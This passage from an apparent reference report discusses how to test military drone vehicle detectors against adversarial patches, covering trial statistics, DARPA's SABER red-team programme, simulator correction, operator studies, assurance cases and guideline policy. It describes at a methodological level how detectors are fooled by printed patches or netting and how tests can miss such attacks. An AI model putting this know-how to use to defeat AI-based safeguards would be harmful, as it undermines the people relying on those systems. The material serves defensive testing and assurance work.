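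Independence is easy to lose as well. HEART's *Overview* describes an adversarial billboard that a vehicle travelling at 30 kilometres an hour would have in view for little more than a second. At 30 frames a second, ten such passes give about 300 frames, but if the detector copes with a patch in one frame it will probably cope in the next. When $m$ frames come from each pass and the correlation between their results is $\rho$, the number of independent trials they are worth is roughly

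$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

If frames from the same pass have a correlation of 0.8, the 300 frames provide about as much information as 12 independent trials. Twelve successes in 12 trials are compatible with a failure rate as high as 22%. The team should therefore count passes rather than frames, and vary the truck, the site and the time of day between passes.

Estimating a break-even share takes more data than people expect. Suppose the team tests both versions of the invented detector on the same 200 patched trucks. The hardened version finds 50 trucks that the plain one misses and misses 20 that the plain one finds, a net gain of 30, or 15 points. On 200 trucks without patches, it gains 6 and loses 18, a net loss of 6 points. The 95% margins are about 8 points on the gain and 5 on the loss, so the break-even share, estimated at 29%, could lie between about 9% and 48%. With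 2,000 trucks of each kind and the same proportions, the range narrows to between 22% and 35%.

A team with 200 pictures can reasonably conclude that hardening helps under attack and hurts slightly otherwise, but it can't tell whether hardening is worthwhile against an enemy who attacks a quarter of the time.

### From the onboard computer to the test range

Step 5 is to repeat the comparison with both models compressed and running on the computer the drone will carry. Earlier radar tests showed that pruning a model to fit a small chip can reduce its robustness while barely changing its clean accuracy. A defence can also slow detection. If it adds 100 milliseconds per frame to a detector that needs 50, the drone processes fewer than seven frames a second instead of 20. The detector then has only six or seven chances to find a truck that is visible for one second through a gap in the trees,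 so a defence that improves detection in each frame may still make the drone more likely to miss the truck.

The best model for step 6 is Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), which DARPA launched in March 2025 to build a red team for military AI. Its premise is that nobody had practically demonstrated adversarial attacks in operational settings. DARPA's *SABER* explains that researchers usually tested them under unrealistically well-controlled conditions, so the risks in battle remained largely unknown. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) adds that laboratory attackers often had full access to the model and data. Field tests could therefore suggest either less or more danger than the laboratory research does.

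SABER's red team attacks whole systems. The programme manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier thinking had focused too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings. The team combines physical objects, adversarial AI, cyber attacks and electronic warfare, but only to disrupt the AI. It must handle several sensors at once, whereas the attacker in Armory's combined radar and optical test alters only one of the two.

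DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes two exercises, one with a ground vehicle that drives itself across rough terrain and one with an autonomous drone. Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments of at least seven days. The red team gets different amounts of information about its target. A defence organisation should also vary how much the red team knows, because this shows how much protection would remain after the enemy captured a drone.

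Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, scores the red team's effectiveness as

$$R=\frac{1}{\theta_P P+\theta_T T+\theta_C C},\qquad P=\frac{N}{B},$$

where $B$ is the system's performance when left alone and $N$ its performance under attack. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of producing the attack, scaled to a common range, and the weights $\theta$ add up to 1. Suppose an attack halves a vehicle's average speed, so $P$ is 0.5, with $T$ at 0.6, $C$ at 0.4 and equal weights. $R$ is then 2. The programme's target for the third experiment is a score 20% above the baseline. If the red team merely learned to prepare the same attack in half the time, $R$ would rise by 25% and the vehicle would be no slower than before.

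That is reasonable for judging a red team, since an attack that takes minutes is more dangerous than one that takes a week. It would be a bad way to judge a defence. A plain drone that succeeds on 90% of missions when left alone and 45% under attack has a $P$ of 0.5. A defended drone that goes from 50% to 40% has a $P$ of 0.8, which looks much sturdier, yet it does worse in both conditions. (For drones, the slides also enter the mission failure rate as $N$, which would reverse the meaning of $P$. The success rate under attack fits the definition.)

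SABER also leaves out the comparison that a transfer test most needs, between a system with the robustness technique and the same system without it. DARPA told bidders that the programme "is not interested in defense", although the red team will share feedback with the people whose systems it attacks. Anyone who uses SABER's methods to study a robustness technique has to bring both versions of the system to the test range.

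No results from the exercises are public so far. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports that BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract. BidPulsar's copy of an award notice, *Securing artificial intelligence for battlefield effective robustness saber*, shows $4.7 million for Lockheed Martin on 1 February 2026, and in May Kitware announced a $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. If the 24-month schedule began with the February awards, the ground exercise should last until about February 2027 and the drone exercise until late that year. The public may not learn much even then, because participants need a security clearance and DARPA must approve any publication.

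A trial can be much simpler if the detector doesn't steer the drone. The team can record raw video and then run the detector on it with and without the robustness technique, so both versions are tested in the same light. The drone has to fly past two sets of patches, one optimised against each version, and the team has to run both versions on all of the footage. If a vehicle drives itself, the two versions need separate runs, because their detections affect the route and therefore what the camera records. The order of these runs should be random, because if the version without the technique always ran in the morning, long shadows could account for the whole difference in results.

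### Are field trials too expensive?

Most project teams could not afford testing on the scale of SABER, whose three contracts alone total $12.6 million. According to Bastian's 2025 slides, the Pentagon also had no testing ground for AI red teams and no proper guidelines for accrediting them, so a small project can't simply hire a red team.

A small field trial can check a simulator, which can then produce the estimates that the trial is too small to provide. For example, tests with three cars on one street and in one car park were enough to show that the simulated ranking of roof sheets and ground strips could be wrong.

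Suppose that the hardened detector finds 60% of patched trucks in 10,000 simulated passes. The team picks 60 of these at random, with their particular heights, angles and lighting, and flies them for real. For each pass $i$, let $y_i$ be 1 if the detector found the truck in the field and 0 if it didn't, and let $s_i$ be the same for the simulated version. The corrected estimate is

$$\hat{q}=\bar{s}+\frac{1}{60}\sum_{i=1}^{60}(y_i-s_i),$$

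where $\bar{s}$ is the 60% from all the simulated passes. If the simulator predicted 36 detections in the chosen passes and the field trial produced 32, the estimate falls by 6.7 points, to about 53%.

That figure's reliability depends on how often the field and simulation results agree on individual passes. If they differ on only four trucks, the 95% margin is about 6 points either way, and matching that without a simulator would take about 240 field passes. If they differ on 20 trucks, 12 in one direction and 8 in the other, the totals are still 36 and 32, but the margin grows to about 15 points. The 60 field passes alone would give a margin of 13 points, so adding the simulator makes the estimate less precise, and the team has learned this from only 60 flights.

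The plain detector needs its own correction because, as with simulated haze, the simulator may be accurate for only one version of the detector. Choosing the flights at random also matters, because teams like to fly where access is easy and the weather is good, and a correction measured there can't be applied to simulated snow. If winter flying is impossible this year, the ODD should record that the winter figures are unchecked. Sixty flights also can't establish a failure rate of 1%, since a rare failure that the simulator leaves out may not appear in any of them.

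A red team can save some of the cost by joining a trial that someone has already paid for. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that Army Cyber Command has spent the past year assessing cyber defences alongside tests of NGC2, the US Army's new command platform, and that its findings go straight to the developers. Two people with printed sheets and a few tarpaulins could join a drone exercise in the same way. They would have to accept the exercise's routes and timetable, so they might get 20 useful passes in a week. If those passes show that the simulator's predictions for the hardened detector are wrong, the organisation need not pay for more until someone has fixed the simulator.

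### What the operators do with it

SABER judges its red team partly by the decisions of a human supervisor who can intervene. A defence needs the same test, because a better detector doesn't always lead to better decisions.

In the invented detector example, the 15-point gain from hardening can disappear when an analyst also looks through the pictures. The plain version misses 60% of patched trucks. If the analyst spots half of those, the total found is 70%. The hardened version misses 45%, but these are harder to spot. If the analyst finds only a third of them, the total is again 70%, and the extra trucks found by hardening are ones the analyst would have found anyway. Hardening might still save time, which the team should measure.

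Each operator should work with both versions, in random order and without knowing which is which. The team records correct decisions, time taken, and how often people overrule the system in each direction. It also has to choose what share of the footage to attack. If half the trucks in the experiment carry patches, operators soon start looking for them, which they wouldn't do on a real watch. If only one truck in 100 carries one, seeing 60 patched trucks takes 6,000 encounters. A sensible compromise is to run most sessions with many attacks, and a few long ones at a realistic rate to see how far attention drops.

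### After an update

Few updates require repeating all eight steps, though new model weights affect nearly all of them. The team returns to step 5 for a new chip and to step 3 for a new region or season. If the enemy captures a drone, the team repeats step 4 with an attacker who has the model.

An army that wants to retrain a detector overnight may not have time for a new red-team attack before release. It can run a stored collection of old attacks in minutes to check whether the new detector has lost protection it used to have, but this doesn't test the protection against an adversarial patch made for the new weights. The team could release the update if it passes the quick test, keep the previous version ready, and have the red team spend the next few days attacking the new one. MAITE is designed partly to let teams repeat a test exactly after an update or for an audit.

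Scores on the stored pictures also become less reliable when engineers reuse the pictures to choose between versions. Suppose engineers train 20 versions that each find 86% of trucks, and choose the one that scores best on the same 300 pictures. If the versions make unrelated errors, the chosen one will typically score almost 90% by luck. The team that decides on release should therefore keep some pictures that the engineers never see, and replace them after using them for a few release decisions.

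## What evidence should let a technique into assurance guidelines?

A project team that tests a technique on its own drone learns whether to use it on that drone. Once the technique is in a guideline, dozens of teams may adopt it without repeating the test, for cameras, regions and enemies that the original testers never considered. Any mistake in the original assessment then affects all their systems. British teams could also use the technique to justify a lower residual risk under JSP 936, and so face less scrutiny.

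A guideline can also give the enemy more reason to attack a defence. In the earlier example, a calculated pattern was worth developing once the enemy could use it on 50 vehicles. If drones with a particular defence patrol an area with only 30 vehicles, the enemy has little reason to develop a pattern that beats it. If a guideline puts that defence on drones along the whole front, the same pattern could protect thousands of vehicles.

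### How a true result can support a false claim

The UK Ministry of Defence's definition requires a safety case to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". The definition appears in ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the ministry's online safety guidance. The application and environment are easily left out when one project uses another's result. Here is a short assurance case with invented figures.

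| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Claim | In daylight, from 60 to 120 metres above roads, the hardened detector finds at least half of the trucks that carry a printed patch. |
| Evidence | In a test, it found 120 of 200 patched trucks, or 60%. |
| Argument | The trucks, patches and viewing conditions in the test were typical of those the drone will meet, so it will find a similar share in use. |

The result is accurate, and 200 trucks are enough to show with 95% confidence that the detection rate is above 53% under the test conditions. But suppose the testers made their patches for the ordinary detector, and the hardened detector finds only 60 of 200 trucks when an enemy makes patches for it. The claim is then false. The mistake is to treat the testers' patches as typical of the enemy's.

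Safety engineers call a reason to doubt such a case a defeater. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) give the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind, which holds unless there is unexpected turbulence higher up. The same "unless" test works on the truck detector. They propose a standard card for each defeater that records where it applies, what risk remains after any fix, and what should prompt another review. They have tried the cards on two case studies but have not yet run user trials.

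| The claim holds unless | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| The enemy makes a patch for the hardened detector | An attack on the finished model |
| Compression for the onboard computer weakens the defence | The same test on that computer |
| Most test flights were at 60 metres | Separate results for each height |
| The enemy uses netting | A test with netting, or a claim limited to printed patches |
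| The testers were too unskilled to make a strong patch | Proof that they can break a defence with a known weakness |

The last row requires a different kind of evidence. *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001) describes draft British rules for air traffic control software that distinguish direct evidence, such as a measurement of the product, from backing evidence that the measurement is credible. The rules also require all evidence to come from a known version of the software. A guideline entry should likewise identify the exact model version tested for each result, because retraining or compression may have changed the model since.

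The team could narrow its claim to patches made without a copy of the detector. That claim might well be true, but it would no longer help once the enemy captured a drone and the detector on it.

### What readiness ratings leave out

Guideline writers may be tempted to rely on technology readiness levels, which run from 1 for a basic principle to 9 for a system proven in operation. In August 2026, Sofia and colleagues at the Munich research institute fortiss rated several civilian methods on this scale and named what each still lacks for defence.

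| Civilian method | Rating | Tested so far | Missing for defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated search for failures in driving software | 5–6 | Faults and rare situations | Jamming, spoofing and loss of sensors |
| Low-power learning on small devices | 5–6 | Benign conditions | Hostile sensor inputs |
| Keeping assurance evidence current after updates | 5–6 | Civilian systems | A demonstration that satisfies a certification authority |
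| Networks that cope with failing links | 6–7 | Ordinary and industrial interference | Switching between modes under jamming |

Levels 5 and 6 mean that a technology has worked in a relevant environment. For the driving tool, that environment was simulated traffic, so its rating doesn't apply to a drone under attack. The scale also measures maturity rather than benefit, so a patch defence could reach level 9 even if the detector found fewer trucks with it than without it.

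The ratings come from fortiss, which helped develop most of the methods it rated and offers itself as a technical partner for the work it recommends. It therefore has an interest in presenting these methods as close to ready, although it is open about the gaps.

Under its timetable, researchers would make adversarial testing their default in 2026 and 2027, then turn the failures they find into an open robustness benchmark between 2027 and 2029. This order is useful because a benchmark built before the testing could contain only failures that somebody had guessed. But guideline writers may have to wait until 2029 for the benchmark, and its stored attacks will become outdated.

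### Four levels of adoption

The levels below are this reference's own synthesis of the evidence, and no ministry has adopted them. "Net advantage" means the same as before.

| Level | What it means for a project | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Require | The team must use the technique unless it shows that the technique harms its system | A net advantage on every kind of system covered, found by several independent testers who attacked each finished model and ran field trials |
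| Recommend | The team uses the technique or explains why not | A net advantage on several military systems, confirmed by someone other than the supplier, with a field trial of at least one |
| Allow under stated conditions | The team may use the technique, and may count its benefit only within those conditions | A net advantage on at least one closely similar system, against an attack made for the technique |
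| Exclude | The team may not count the technique as protection | An attack that removes the benefit, or a loss that outweighs it at any plausible rate of attack |

A technique that nobody has tried on military data doesn't belong at any of these levels. Teams should be free to experiment with it, but using it should not lower their risk rating.

Even a long run of successes doesn't show that a technique will work on the next system. If it has helped in all of $n$ projects, and these are a fair sample, the share of projects in which it fails could still be as high as

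$$1-0.05^{1/n}$$

at 95% confidence. That is 45% after five projects and 26% after ten. Each team therefore needs to compare its own system with and without the technique, even when the guideline requires it. The early steps of the test procedure make this fairly cheap.

A good average result can justify allowing a technique without justifying a requirement to use it. Suppose a technique has a net gain of 10 points in four of ten projects and a net loss of 5 points in the other six. The average gain is 1 point if all ten must use it, but 4 points if each team tests it first and keeps it only where it helps.

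A measurement can reach the top level with less evidence than a defence, because reporting an extra score doesn't make the detector worse. A guideline could already require teams to attack the finished model and report how many vehicles it still detects.

### A sample clause

A clause that allows training against printed patches might read as follows. The figures are illustrative.

| Part | Wording |
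|---|---|
| Scope | Teams may use patch training for detectors of road vehicles in daylight colour video, from 60 to 120 metres above roads. This clause does not cover snow, thermal cameras or radar. |
| Threat model | The enemy has a working copy of the detector and can lay one printed sheet of up to one square metre on each vehicle. |
| Evidence | The team must run hardened and ordinary versions on the drone's own computer and make separate patches for each. It must report vehicles found, false alarms per hour, and the share of attacks at which hardening breaks even. |
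| Retest triggers | The team must repeat the affected tests after any change of weights, camera, onboard computer or region, after the enemy adopts a new covering, and after an unexplained fall in detections. |
| Expiry | Approval ends six months after the last attack test on the current weights. |
| Remaining risk | The head of the drone programme owns the risk from netting, multiple sheets and any other attack outside the threat model, and must accept it in writing. |

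When approval ends, the detector should keep running, because a missed deadline could otherwise remove a useful defence in the middle of a campaign. But the team has to rate the risk as if the detector did nothing.

The length of the approval depends on how quickly researchers and enemies find ways past similar defences. If these defences fail at a steady rate and half fail within two years, the chance that one has failed after $t$ years is $1-2^{-t/2}$. That is 16% after six months and 29% after a year. Nobody knows the rate for military patch defences, so six months is a guess that the ministry should revise as it gains experience.

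The retest triggers resemble a proposal in a CSIS brief on British procurement, which recommends that contracts specify in advance the conditions for retraining and who decides. Its examples include declining performance, incident reports from operators and changes in the environment. The brief also recommends faster approval for routine updates, such as retraining on fresh data for the same kind of operation, than for changes of design or purpose. That distinction works for ordinary accuracy but is risky for robustness, because even routine retraining changes the weights, so the model needs new attack tests.

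### Where the evidence enters a programme

The 2025 American framework by Kapusta and colleagues has three phases: preparing for assurance, establishing it and maintaining it. Developers first define their claims and the evidence they will need, then test and improve the system until the responsible people accept the assurance case. After fielding, they reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes and when unexpected risks appear. By design, the framework leaves the choice of test methods and acceptable risk to others, so a guideline on robustness could specify both.

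In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) followed an imaginary targeting system through the planning stage of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software. They judged whether official guidance explained what the programme office should do. The table matches parts of the sample clause to the documents they examined, to show where it would fit in American procurement.

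| Part of the clause | Phase | Planning document | Guidance on the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope, threat model and comparison | Prepare and establish | Test Strategy | Explicit |
| Exact version of the model | All three | Cybersecurity Strategy and Program Protection Plan | Partial |
| Retest triggers and expiry | Maintain | Product Support Strategy | Partial |

The team gets explicit testing guidance only if it also finds the CDAO's separate documents on AI. The larger gap comes after fielding, where Lugo and Davis found no standard way to detect declining performance and no threshold for retraining or renewed approval. They warn that a programme office might treat a new model as an ordinary software update and skip the checks it needs. A fixed expiry date in the Product Support Strategy would help because it takes effect even if nobody notices a problem.

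The study found weak points in the written guidance rather than failures in real programmes. The system was hypothetical, and one analyst made all the judgements. As a control, the study put a conventional flight-planning program through the same process and found the existing guidance generally sufficient, which suggests that the gaps are specific to AI.

### Should guidelines name techniques or set goals?

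Penny and colleagues illustrate this choice with a cliff. A goal-based rule requires the owner to keep people from falling over the edge, while a prescriptive rule requires a one-metre-high rail. They see three faults in prescription. Owners can do what the rule demands and leave responsibility for safety with the regulator. Rules based on past experience may be unsuitable, or even dangerous, for a new design. Rules also lock in the best practice of their time, which may later stop people from using something better.

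All three faults matter for AI defences, which researchers have often broken soon after publication. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) similarly objects to proposals to turn safety arguments for advanced AI into hard standards. Safety cases are supposed to change with the system and its context, so fixing them as rules undermines their purpose.

But prescription has a practical advantage. Anyone with a tape measure can check that a guardrail has the required dimensions, but it takes an expert to judge whether some other arrangement will keep people from falling. Defence organisations are short of AI experts. Lugo and Davis argue that AI needs more prescriptive guidance than conventional software because its practices are still maturing. Without it, they say, buyers must already know what to ask for or accept whatever the contractor proposes. Rae and McDermid (2012), in *Goal-Based Safety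 Standards*, looked for an empirical basis for preferring either prescriptive or goal-based standards and reached no definitive conclusion.

For robustness, it is probably better to prescribe the test and leave the choice of defence open. A small team then knows what to measure and can switch to a better defence without waiting for a new edition of the guideline. Listing a few defences as allowed options would give the team a starting point. The guideline could also require stronger evidence as the stakes rise. The air traffic rules do this with five levels of rigour, and the higher levels call for a second, independent argument. For a patch defence, a mathematical certificate could supplement an attack test.

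### Should armies field techniques quickly or test them fully?

Soldiers have to manage without a technique while it is being tested. According to CSIS, the UK used to take an average of 6.5 years to award contracts worth more than £20 million, and in April 2026 it opened a three-month route for software and AI. A defence that took six years to prepare might be ready for coverings that the enemy had stopped using long before. Sofia and colleagues cite experience in Ukraine as evidence that rapid software changes can affect results on the battlefield within months. Early use also gives engineers real attacks to study, which no test range can fully imitate.

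Not all supporters of faster deployment want less testing. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* reports a suggestion to train qualified AI testers within units, so that updates don't have to go back to a central facility in wartime. Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* warns against treating AI as something that needs more research instead of wide adoption. But its examples, such as drafting contracts and predicting maintenance needs, are little evidence about a detector that an enemy is trying to fool.

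The case for full testing rests on unforeseen failures. In 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) explains that the batteries worked largely automatically and that their operators had learned to trust them unconditionally. But the Patriot had already been tested for decades, so the episode better supports testing how operators respond to errors than testing for longer.

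Kane and Chaudhry are more worried about current practice. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of release. Its independent office for operational testing lost about half its staff in 2025 and has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. They would speed up security accreditation, which checks whether software endangers the network and can take 12 to 18 months, but keep a separate, independent check of whether the software does what its supplier claims.

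How much evidence a technique needs before fielding depends on what the army gives up by fielding it. Suppose a defence would help the army find 30 more trucks while testing continues if it works, and 10 fewer if it doesn't. Fielding it immediately is worthwhile if the chance that it works is above $10/(30+10)$, or 25%. Now suppose the unit trusts the defence enough to reassign the analyst who checks the pictures, so that the army would find 200 fewer trucks if the defence fails. The chance that it works would then have to be above $200/(30+200)$, or 87%.

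An army can therefore reasonably field a technique early as an extra safeguard, as long as operators can switch it off. It should require the full evidence before the technique replaces another safeguard or lowers a risk rating.

### Should defence requirements be public?

CSIS recommends that the UK's Defence AI Centre publish the minimum assurance needed at each of JSP 936's five risk levels. Suppliers would then know what to build, and independent assessors would know what to check. Small companies would probably benefit most, since they have fewer contacts inside the ministry than the large contractors. Publication would also let outside researchers look for mistakes in the test method and let allies use it without negotiating access.

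An enemy can also read a public requirement, and anyone who saw the sample clause would know to try two sheets, or one larger than a square metre. Sofia and colleagues point out that an adversary can look for conditions that testing did not cover. A published list of tested conditions would shorten that search. Suppliers could also tune their models to score well on published test pictures without making the models more robust.

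The ministry can avoid most of this conflict by publishing the method and keeping the details secret. The public part can include the four levels, the comparison with an ordinary model, the kinds of attack and the report format. The numerical limits, test pictures, scores and known failures of fielded systems should stay secret, as should the list of risks a programme has accepted. Suppliers with clearance would still need to see some of the limits.

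The name of an approved technique can usually be public, because a proper test already assumes that the enemy knows it. A technique that works only while its name is secret should fail that test. The technique's limits are worth keeping secret, but they will not stay secret, since an enemy who captures a drone can find many of them by experiment. The open benchmark that fortiss proposes raises the same problem, because its most valuable entries would be failures of real systems. Its organisers could withhold each failure until the armed forces had fixed the affected systems.
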